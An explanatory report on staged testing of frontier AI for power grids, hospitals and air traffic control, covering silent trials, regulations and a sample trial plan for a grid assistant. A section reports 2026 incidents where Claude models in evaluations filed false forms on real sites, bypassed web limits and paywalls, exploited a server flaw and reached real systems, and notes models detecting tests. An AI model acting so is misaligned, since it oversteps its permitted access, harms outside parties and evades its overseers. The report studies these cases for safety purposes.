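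The US government also tests models, but companies take part voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order in June created a 30-day review window for the models most capable in cybersecurity. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order does not let the government approve or block a launch. The government may have other ways to do so. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, says Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a government export-control directive.

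In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for these reviews. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it. A hospital or power company cannot tell what a government review covered without seeing the criteria.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. In December, the companies set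 these dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls |
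| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The companies have not set a date by which the auditors must finish, and the commitments remain voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also lists among their aims. Anthropic's policy covers similar subjects.

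An auditor could find that every control works and still not know whether a model gives safe advice to ambulance dispatchers. None of the dates is tied to a model's release, so a company could launch a new model before its auditor had reported on anything. Still, an auditor who examined how OpenAI decided to launch GPT-4o might have asked why nobody followed up on the testers' unease about it.

### Learning from release under commercial pressure

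OpenAI and Anthropic defend gradual release partly by arguing that tests cannot anticipate everything. OpenAI argues that real use helps it find subtle problems, and the GPT-4o episode supports this, since a weekend of public use revealed what months of development and testing had missed. Waiting also keeps a better model from people who would benefit from it, as happened when NOAA's more accurate hurricane tracks stayed experimental through the 2025 season.

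Critics reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to stop testing too early. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll measures public trust, so it cannot show that any particular release was premature.

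Anthropic's policy is better evidence for the critics. In it, the company acknowledges that safety work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, and it gave up its unconditional commitment to pause partly because competitors might not pause too. The GPT-4o case is less clear. OpenAI blamed its reading of the test results and did not mention a deadline, though a company under less pressure to keep releasing updates might have found it easier to wait.

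Also, although the GPT-4o rollout was called gradual, it went from the first users to everyone in about a day. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, the new model would still have reached about five million people, but not the other 495 million. The pause would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to look for the signs that alarmed it that weekend, because the A/B test had already shown that a small group of users liked the model.

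## What trials do power grids, hospitals and air traffic control require of AI?

In the best-documented cases, the organisations that run critical infrastructure use frontier AI to advise staff and leave control of the equipment to people and conventional software. Hospitals' silent trials are the closest equivalent to a weather centre's parallel run, but they are often voluntary. European air traffic services must set safety criteria before they change their systems, whatever the technology. The European Union's AI Act will impose testing rules on some AI in power and water supply from December 2027. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a postponement took effect six days before that date.

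### Language models in the grid control room

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes where each kind of AI typically works:

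| Level | What it contains | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Sensors, actuators and local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2–3 | Systems that supervise one process or a whole site | Predictive models that warn of faults, plan maintenance or recommend actions |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on data copied out of the control network |

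A language model on a business network can still affect physical equipment. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States, uses AI agents to help review outage requests. Power companies send these requests when they want to take a generator or transmission line out of service, and CAISO's staff check whether the grid can run reliably without it. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day, and the reviews take about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages.

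OATI, which built the tool with CAISO, describes it in Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. According to this account, one agent analyses the next day's requests overnight and flags anything unusual, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. The system processes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers can see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision.

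The project began with several months of listening sessions. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked and what caused their difficulties. The staff were involved earlier than most forecasters are with a new weather model, which probably helped OATI choose a useful task. But Khuhro, an OATI executive, doesn't say how often the tool misses a problem or describe a period when it ran alongside the normal review with its output hidden. The eight minutes also can't be compared with the 40 hours, because the reviewers still have their own work to do afterwards.

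When Khuhro and engineers from CAISO and two research organisations discussed such tools at a conference in 2026, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing its output with that of older methods, testing each use separately, and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. How much protection people give depends on what they do with the output. Suppose that the tool and the reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and that their mistakes are independent:

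| How reviewers work | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10% |
| With the tool, but still checking every request as carefully as before | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Checking only the requests that the tool flags | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% |

In the last case, a dangerous request gets through if either the tool or the reviewer misses it, so the two together catch fewer than the reviewers would alone. The figures are invented, but people are tempted to use tools this way. Latitude Media quotes an example in which the system picks out the three most important documents for 200 outages, and the time saved comes from not reading the rest.

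Unlike many other users of language models, grid operators can check a recommendation with a contingency analysis, a physics-based simulation of whether the grid would keep running after losing a line or generator. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has described agents that rerun this analysis on their own recommendations. The laboratory's speaker on the panel warned that language models make up types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. The simulation would catch a recommendation that overloads a line, but not one based on an out-of-date record of which lines are in service.

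Many other control-room projects are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, has put online a demonstration of a language model that explains grid alarms, and an early version covered a single substation. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents another alarm tool, which runs on a local AI model so that data can stay on site. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a research assistant that lets operators request several kinds of grid analysis in ordinary language. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations in real time, but these may be much simpler than frontier AI.

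Poor records may limit wider use of AI. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an expert told Wilden (2026) that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a utility could run a long trial and still learn little from a failure.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In a hospital's silent trial, the AI model runs on real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way for a hospital to test whether a model works on its own patients, which results from elsewhere cannot establish.

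A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a failure that the developers' own tests had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's model, which was trained to predict from ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. One measure of its performance was the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

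| Test | AUC | Obstructed kidneys detected | Unobstructed kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same kidneys, after a change to the image files | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

On live patients, the model had classified every kidney as obstructed, mainly because the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

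A doctor might have noticed little difference between the two kinds of file. The fault was in how the data reached the model, so a larger test on the original images would not have revealed it. The team also needed the second silent trial because it had used the results of the first to make its correction.

Even the corrected model would raise many false alarms. The second trial included 75 obstructed kidneys and 636 unobstructed ones. At the rates in the table, the model would flag about 73 of the obstructed kidneys and 293 of the unobstructed ones, so only one flagged kidney in five would be obstructed. The team had set the threshold to miss few cases, because a missed obstruction could do serious harm. Whether the model would spare infants unnecessary tests depends on how doctors respond to the false alarms.

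Published silent trials are scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and found only 18 studies of how clinical AI was tested or monitored after its development. It names three, including the Toronto trial, that ran a model silently or described shadow mode as a step towards use. The true number is certainly higher, since the review excluded preprints and did not systematically search hospitals' internal reports. It also cites a 2026 review of silent trials, which found that researchers used inconsistent terms and had no formal guidance on how to run one.

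In most silent trials, researchers measure accuracy and look for changes in the patients or the data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted how long each of 1,052 admissions would last, and the researchers scored its predictions month by month against the actual stays. Other teams have also tracked admissions, technical failures and the share of tests that came back positive, because a model's average score can stay steady while its predictions get worse for some patients.

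Hiding the output also makes the results easier to interpret. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues describe research showing that a successful model can appear to get worse for this reason, and that retraining it on those outcomes could do harm. A silent trial avoids this problem because the doctors cannot respond to the warning. But it also raises an ethical problem, since a correct warning helps nobody while the trial lasts.

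### An AI agent reads cancer patients' notes

A recent American trial tested a system built on language models in three stages. Immunotherapy drugs can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs, and the evidence is often hard to find in doctors' notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI agents built to search the notes for six such conditions, grade their severity and record whether the doctor blamed the drug.

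The first stage used 263 old notes that experts had already labelled. The researchers scored the system with F1, which combines the share of its findings that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.92 for detecting current conditions when agents did the hardest steps three times and another agent settled disagreements, and 0.78 without this repetition. The best version used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and cost about two cents a note.

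From May to July 2025, the system ran silently on 884 new notes. Its F1 score was 0.72 for current conditions and 0.79 for past ones, but these scores combine detection with other judgements, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.92. On whether the doctor blamed the drug, the score fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 to 0.77. The system's severity grades fully matched the human reviewer's in 62% of the notes. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the mix of patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

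In the third stage, 17 research staff each reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions, in random order. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds. The odds of getting every label for a condition right rose by 45%, but the range of uncertainty ran from almost no improvement to a doubling.

The staff also agreed with one another far more often. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement on the severity of current conditions rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. But people who see the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong, and the staff's accuracy in grading severity did not improve significantly. Of the 14 participants whose accuracy changed, eight did better with the suggestions and six did worse.

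### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial could not have revealed any of the third-stage results, because they depend on people seeing the output. For this reason, *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, separates silent trials from studies in which clinicians see the output. A silent trial can detect a fall in accuracy or a change in the patients. Researchers have to show clinicians the output to learn whether it changes their decisions, adds to their workload, wears them out with alerts or leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking.

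El Arab and colleagues found examples of such problems. One study of a tool for reading scans recorded a probable case of automation bias. In another, a language model helped doctors interpret brain scans more accurately on average but led them to change some correct answers to wrong ones. A hospital could therefore measure a model's error rate precisely in a silent trial and still misjudge the risk to patients, because harm depends on which errors staff catch.

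*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats silent running as the second stage of testing, before any use in patient care. At that stage in the United States, a research ethics board must check whether the software counts as a medical device. The guide also recommends testing the system on difficult inputs, such as X-rays distorted by metal implants, before the next stage.

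Manufacturers can get a medical AI device authorised without completing such a sequence. *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI devices, of which researchers could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial. That is about 34 devices, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Hospitals may have run unregistered silent trials of others, but a hospital choosing a product could not rely on finding the results.

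### Shadow mode and live trials in air traffic control

Air traffic services also test new tools in steps. A typical European sequence begins with a computer simulating both pilots and controllers, followed by simulations with working controllers. The tool then runs in shadow mode on live radar data and flight plans. In a live trial, controllers use the new tool on real flights, usually in a limited area or at quiet times, with the old system ready to take over.

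Shadow mode suits a tool that predicts where aircraft will be, because radar soon shows whether the prediction was right. It works less well for a tool that warns of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers normally turn one of the aircraft away in time, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm, and researchers have to calculate what would have happened without the turn.

An AI system that gives instructions is even harder to test in a shadow trial. If it would have sent a flight left and the controller sends it right, the AI system is then responding to traffic that its own decisions would not have produced. After a few such differences, the comparison means little. Simulation avoids this problem because the simulated aircraft follow the AI system's instructions. Britain's Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University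 of Exeter, trains AI agents in a simulated copy of English airspace and planned to follow this with shadow trials beside working controllers.

EU Regulation 2017/373 makes some of this discipline compulsory. Before an air traffic services provider changes its equipment, procedures or staffing arrangements, it must set safety criteria, show that the changed service will meet them, and decide what to monitor afterwards. The national authority chooses which changes to review, and the provider needs its approval before putting those into service. The provider can choose its evidence, so a shadow-mode trial is allowed but not required.

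### What the rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is responsible for grid reliability in North America. Its standards are mandatory, and operators it has certified make the control-room decisions. One standard, CIP-010, requires companies to test software changes on their most critical control systems. The test must show that security controls still work, but it does not have to show that the software gives good advice. NERC has also examined AI in real-time operations in a non-binding white paper, which the American Public Power Association has summarised.

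*AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, points out that NERC's security standards were not written for AI that learns in service or changes often. The standards may also not cover advisory tools, because they concentrate on systems whose failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes. For example, a tool that reviews tomorrow's outages overnight could fall outside that definition.

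| Rule | Binding? | Parallel run required? | Criteria set beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' guidance | No | No | Recommends thresholds for returning to a non-AI system |
| NERC standard CIP-010 | Yes | No | Existing security controls must still work |
| EU Regulation 2017/373, air traffic | Yes | No | Safety criteria, which the provider sets and justifies |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | No | Measures and thresholds suited to the system's purpose |
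| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Yes, for companies that choose real-world testing | No | A serious incident halts the test unless the company reduces the risk at once |

The CISA guidance comes closest to describing a staged operational trial for AI in control systems. It advises companies to test first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in service, including real hardware, and finally in production. It also advises them to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

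It also gives an invented example of go/no-go criteria for an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, use no more than 80% of the network's capacity, and rarely raise false alarms. The example does not define "rarely" or limit missed failures, which could be the most expensive mistakes. The whole document is voluntary, so a water company, for example, could ignore it.

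### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are safety components used in managing road traffic, important digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Systems that sort emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or prioritise emergency patients are also high-risk. Aviation equipment comes under separate legislation, so the Act's testing rules do not apply to it directly.

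These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* places critical infrastructure in the first group. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to explain the requirements were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the law also amended the EU's civil aviation regulation.

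Article 9 contains the Act's nearest equivalent to go/no-go criteria. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must test the system before sale against measures and thresholds defined in advance. This is stricter than anything in the CISA guidance, but the provider chooses the thresholds, and testing in real-world conditions is optional.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems before they are sold. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority and get its approval. In some countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, qualified staff must supervise, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's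 output. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test.

A silent trial would easily meet the condition that output can be disregarded, since nobody acts on it. An AI system that opens valves in a water network might not, because released water cannot be put back. Consent is also simpler to obtain in a hospital than in a town where every household drinks from the same supply. Outsiders may hear little about tests involving critical infrastructure, because providers register them with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database.

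Once a high-risk system is on the market, the provider must collect data on its performance throughout its life. The organisation using it must also monitor it and suspend use if it appears dangerous. Providers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. These duties apply to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect on power and water companies before December 2027.

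Even then, much of the advice that language models give to staff may fall outside the rules. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as those that monitor water pressure. A tool that summarises outage requests for a human reviewer does not obviously fit that description, though a mistake in the summary could contribute to a blackout. Its supplier could reasonably argue that it does not have to test the tool for the authorities.

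## Which of the forecasters' tests would work on frontier AI?

A power company or hospital can run a staged trial even where no rule requires one. The forecasters' methods work best for advisory uses, in which an AI model drafts or recommends something and a person decides. They work poorly for agents, because an agent's actions change the situation being tested and can affect people outside the test. Keeping the model unchanged during a trial is difficult in both cases, because most operators rent their frontier models from companies that can change them.

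The forecasters' tests rely on five conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

| Condition in forecasting | AI that advises staff | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The truth arrives within days | For some tasks, such as predicting tomorrow's ambulance calls | Only for the actions the agent actually took |
| The centre can score every case | Often only with simulations or expert judges | Harder, because an agent may reach a good result by unacceptable means |
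| Running the candidate does not change the weather | Holds if nobody sees the output | Holds only in a simulation or an isolated copy of the system |
| The candidate does not respond to being tested | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The centre controls the version | Only by contract, or if the operator runs the model itself | The same, and the websites and tools the agent uses can change too |

### The parallel run

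A parallel run works in forecasting because both models predict the same event and the centre can soon observe it. Even then, the centre knows only approximately what happened. Buizza and colleagues point out that as forecasts have improved, their errors have become closer in size to the uncertainty in the observations and analyses that centres use to judge them, so small differences need more careful interpretation.

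Some of the work frontier AI would do can be checked against later events, as forecasts are. If a model predicts which pumps will fail this month, the water company can see which ones did. But no later event shows whether an incident summary was good, and two different plans for the same repair may both be safe.

The easiest substitute is to compare the model's answers with what staff did, but this measures agreement instead of quality. If staff make a mistake in 2% of cases, a model that never made a mistake would agree with them at most 98% of the time, while a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. An operator therefore needs another reference, such as a physics simulation or a panel of experts who don't know which answers came from the model.

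Advisory AI can fully meet the condition that running the candidate changes nothing, as it does in hospitals' silent trials. Similar trials of agents have the same problem as shadow trials of AI air traffic controllers, because what happens next depends on the person's decisions, not the agent's.

The agent's path soon diverges from the person's. If they choose the same action 95% of the time at each step, the chance that they are still on the same path is about 60% after 10 steps (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% after 50. Testers can return the agent to the real situation before every step and score only its next action. This is worth doing, but it cannot show whether the agent would recover from its own mistakes or make them worse.

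Replay, meaning a test on past cases, avoids some of these problems but has others. Researchers often test weather models with reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that forecasting centres produce some time later. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* warns that a reanalysis may contain information that physics-based models did not have when they made their forecasts. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which concerns forecasts for small farmers, notes that models can perform worse in live use than on past data and recommends that developers disclose such differences.

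An operator's archive can mislead in the same way. It may now show the correct position of a switch that staff recorded wrongly at the time. A frontier model's training data may also include accounts of a famous blackout, so sound advice on that case would be little evidence that the model could advise well on a new one.

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* also says that if AI agents build a forecast model, researchers need a way to confirm that the agents did not misuse the test data, for example by hacking an internal system to find an answer key. An operator should therefore keep the test cases and their answers where neither the model nor its supplier's agents can reach them.

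### When the test itself affects the public

A bad forecast in a parallel run cannot harm anyone if nobody uses it, but tests of AI agents lack this built-in protection, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the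 event.

During Anthropic's tests, its AI model also filed 20 applications for temporary visas on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the government had not processed any of them when the filings came to light. The White House demanded incident reports and corrective action, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026).

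Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

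If an agent's habit of working around obstacles has minimal effects on a website, that is weak evidence that the habit would be safe in a control room. Power systems have interlocks, which block operations that would be dangerous in the equipment's current state, and an agent that worked around one could kill someone.

In a more serious set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is not an estimate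 for ordinary customers, who rarely ask for a cyberattack and do not get the model without safeguards.

Removing internet access is an obvious remedy, but testers can wrongly believe they have done it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a batch containing the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

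Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack. This seems reasonable for a hospital that uses Claude to draft letters, but it is less reassuring for a utility whose security team wants an agent to look for weaknesses in the utility's network. When Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

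Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since stopped giving its internal evaluations live web access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a program that watches for attempts to escape the test environment. When the program detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. An infrastructure operator could use the same kind of automatic stop.

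These measures make tests safer but less like the work the agent will do. Forecasters avoid this problem because they can give the candidate all the live data without endangering the public. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to test it first in a simulation that responds to its actions, then in an isolated copy of the real system. After that, the agent could take live actions that staff can undo, with a person approving each one.

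### The test bed

Test beds work when the exercise is close enough to normal operations that people and models behave as they would in service. Germany's weather service went further and had forecasters evaluate its AI model, AICON, in their daily work. From September 2025 they compared its output with that of the service's physics-based global model and other systems. *AICON* (2026) calls this kind of review essential before full deployment at a national weather service, whose users include fire services, aviation and energy companies.

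Hospitals and grid operators can copy the human side of this fairly easily by having nurses or control-room staff try an assistant on realistic cases, under time pressure, and explain what gets in their way. But while forecasters can all look at the same weather map, each user of a language model writes a different request and may get a different answer. A grid planner may forget to mention, for example, that a nearby line is out of service. The organisers should therefore keep the requests as well as the answers, and check whether the model asks for missing information.

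The model's own behaviour is harder to test, because a language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A weather model computes the same forecast either way, but recent work, including *EvalDetectBench* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), indicates that language models can often tell when they are being tested. An operator should therefore give more weight to results from shadow mode on real work than to those from a staged exercise.

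### The freeze

A weather centre can freeze a candidate because it controls the code, the computers and the date of the switch. NCEP's 2007 criteria protected that control. They required code that NCEP staff could modify and systems that met agreed standards for responding to emergencies. Developers also had to negotiate changes to shared formats and programs with NCEP staff and test those changes across NCEP's other systems.

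A company that rents a frontier model has no such control unless its contract provides it. The supplier may retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt or tighten the filters that block certain requests. OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 was a sensible way to protect the public, but if a hospital had been halfway through a trial, its earlier results would have come from a slightly different system. The supplier may also cut off access entirely, as Anthropic temporarily did with two models in June 2026 after a government directive.

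An operator should therefore try to freeze more than the model:

- the model version and the supplier's standing instructions
- the filters and the operator's own instructions
- the documents the model can search and the tools it can use
- the format of the data it receives

The last item is easy to overlook. Different image files were enough to ruin an AI model's results in the Toronto kidney trial, and ECMWF's AI weather models got worse when they were given a better starting analysis.

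Some suppliers may agree to keep a specific version of a model available and to give notice of changes. The operator can also send the model a fixed set of cases every day, which should reveal a large unannounced change, though the variation in a language model's answers could hide a small one. Running a downloadable model on the operator's own computers gives the most control, but the operator must then secure and maintain it, which would be hard for a small water company.

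*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* recommends disclosing any changes to a weather model since the version that produced its past scores. The same disclosure would help buyers of frontier AI, who may not know whether impressive test results apply to the version on sale.

### Written go/no-go criteria

Criteria written in advance are useful if the scores reflect what users need and developers have not simply trained the candidate to score well. The second condition holds less well in forecasting too, now that developers train AI weather models on much the same scores used to evaluate them. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) predicts that the risk of overfitting, in which a model does well on the test but less well elsewhere, will grow for both AI and physics-based models as evaluation has more influence on development.

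An operator has an advantage over the supplier in testing a model, because it can write criteria for one task and use cases that no supplier has seen. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* recommends evaluating models at the level of the application, where their effects on society occur. For a grid assistant, this means judging whether its plan would keep a crew safe rather than how well it reads.

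The criteria should also cover refusals and delays, since a correct plan is of little use if it reaches the crew an hour late. The operator also needs to know how often its current process goes wrong. Otherwise, it cannot apply the forecasters' basic rule that a candidate system should be at least as good as the one it would replace.

Trials of agents should assess their methods as well as their results. An agent might get the right meter reading by using a colleague's password, and it would pass if it were scored only on the reading. The operator should decide before the trial which methods are unacceptable, and treat any use of them as a failure even if the agent completes the task.

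### A trial for a grid assistant

Before a crew repairs a power line, staff write a switching plan. It lists which switches to open and close, and in what order, so that the line is dead while the crew works and other customers keep their supply. A company that prepares 200 such plans a day might want an AI assistant to write the drafts. The assistant could not operate any switches, and a second person would still have to approve every plan.

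Before the trial, the company defines a dangerous error as any step that could expose a worker to live equipment, send power into equipment that a crew has earthed, or overload another line. It authorises a control-room manager outside the project to stop the trial. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real company would have to justify its own.

| Stage | What happens | Pass | Hold | Stop |
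|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 2 weeks | The assistant drafts plans for 2,000 past jobs, using only the records staff had at the time | No dangerous errors, and at most 5% of drafts need significant correction | More than 5% need correction, or judges cannot agree whether a plan is safe | Any dangerous error; the developers correct it and start again with different jobs |
| Shadow mode, 30 days | The assistant drafts a plan for every new job, but planners do not see it | No dangerous errors, and 99% of drafts arrive in time | The supplier changes the model, or a data feed fails; after a model change, the count restarts | Any dangerous error |
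| Supervised use, 60 days | Planners see the drafts on half of the shifts, chosen at random | Approved plans are at least as safe as on the other shifts, and checks miss at most four of 200 planted errors | Planners accept drafts much faster but miss more errors | A real dangerous error gets past the checks |
| Limited live use, 90 days | At a few substations, planners edit the drafts for routine jobs instead of writing their own plans | No dangerous errors in approved plans, and no rise in corrections | Severe weather, an unusual grid condition or a new model version; planners go back to writing the plans | A dangerous error gets past the checks, or the assistant tries to get around a restriction |

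In shadow mode, nobody carries out the assistant's plans, so the company can't score them by their results. Instead, a simulation can check every draft for overloads, and a simple program can check that each step follows the company's safety rules. Experienced engineers have to judge the rest. They should also judge the staff's plans, without knowing who wrote which, so that the company learns its staff's error rate as well as the assistant's.

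If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing 200 drafts a day would take 50 hours. The engineers could instead review only the drafts that differ in substance from the staff's plan. If one draft in five differed, the work would fall to 10 hours a day. The engineers would also need to review a sample of the others, because the assistant and the staff may make the same mistake.

Planted errors let the company test its checks without waiting for a real failure. During supervised use, the organisers alter some drafts and record whether the planner, the simulation or the second person detects the errors. Software must stop the altered plans from reaching a crew, even if no check detects the errors.

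### How much do 30 clean days prove?

Suppose the assistant gets through shadow mode without a dangerous error. It has drafted 30 × 200 = 6,000 plans. If its true rate of dangerous errors is p and the plans are independent, the chance of 6,000 plans with no such error is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 6,000 = 1 in 2,000

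The same shortcut, three divided by the number of cases, works for any long trial with no failures. These are the results at 200 plans a day:

| Rate the company wants to rule out | Plans needed with no dangerous error | Days | Dangerous drafts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 30 | 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,500 | 0.7 |

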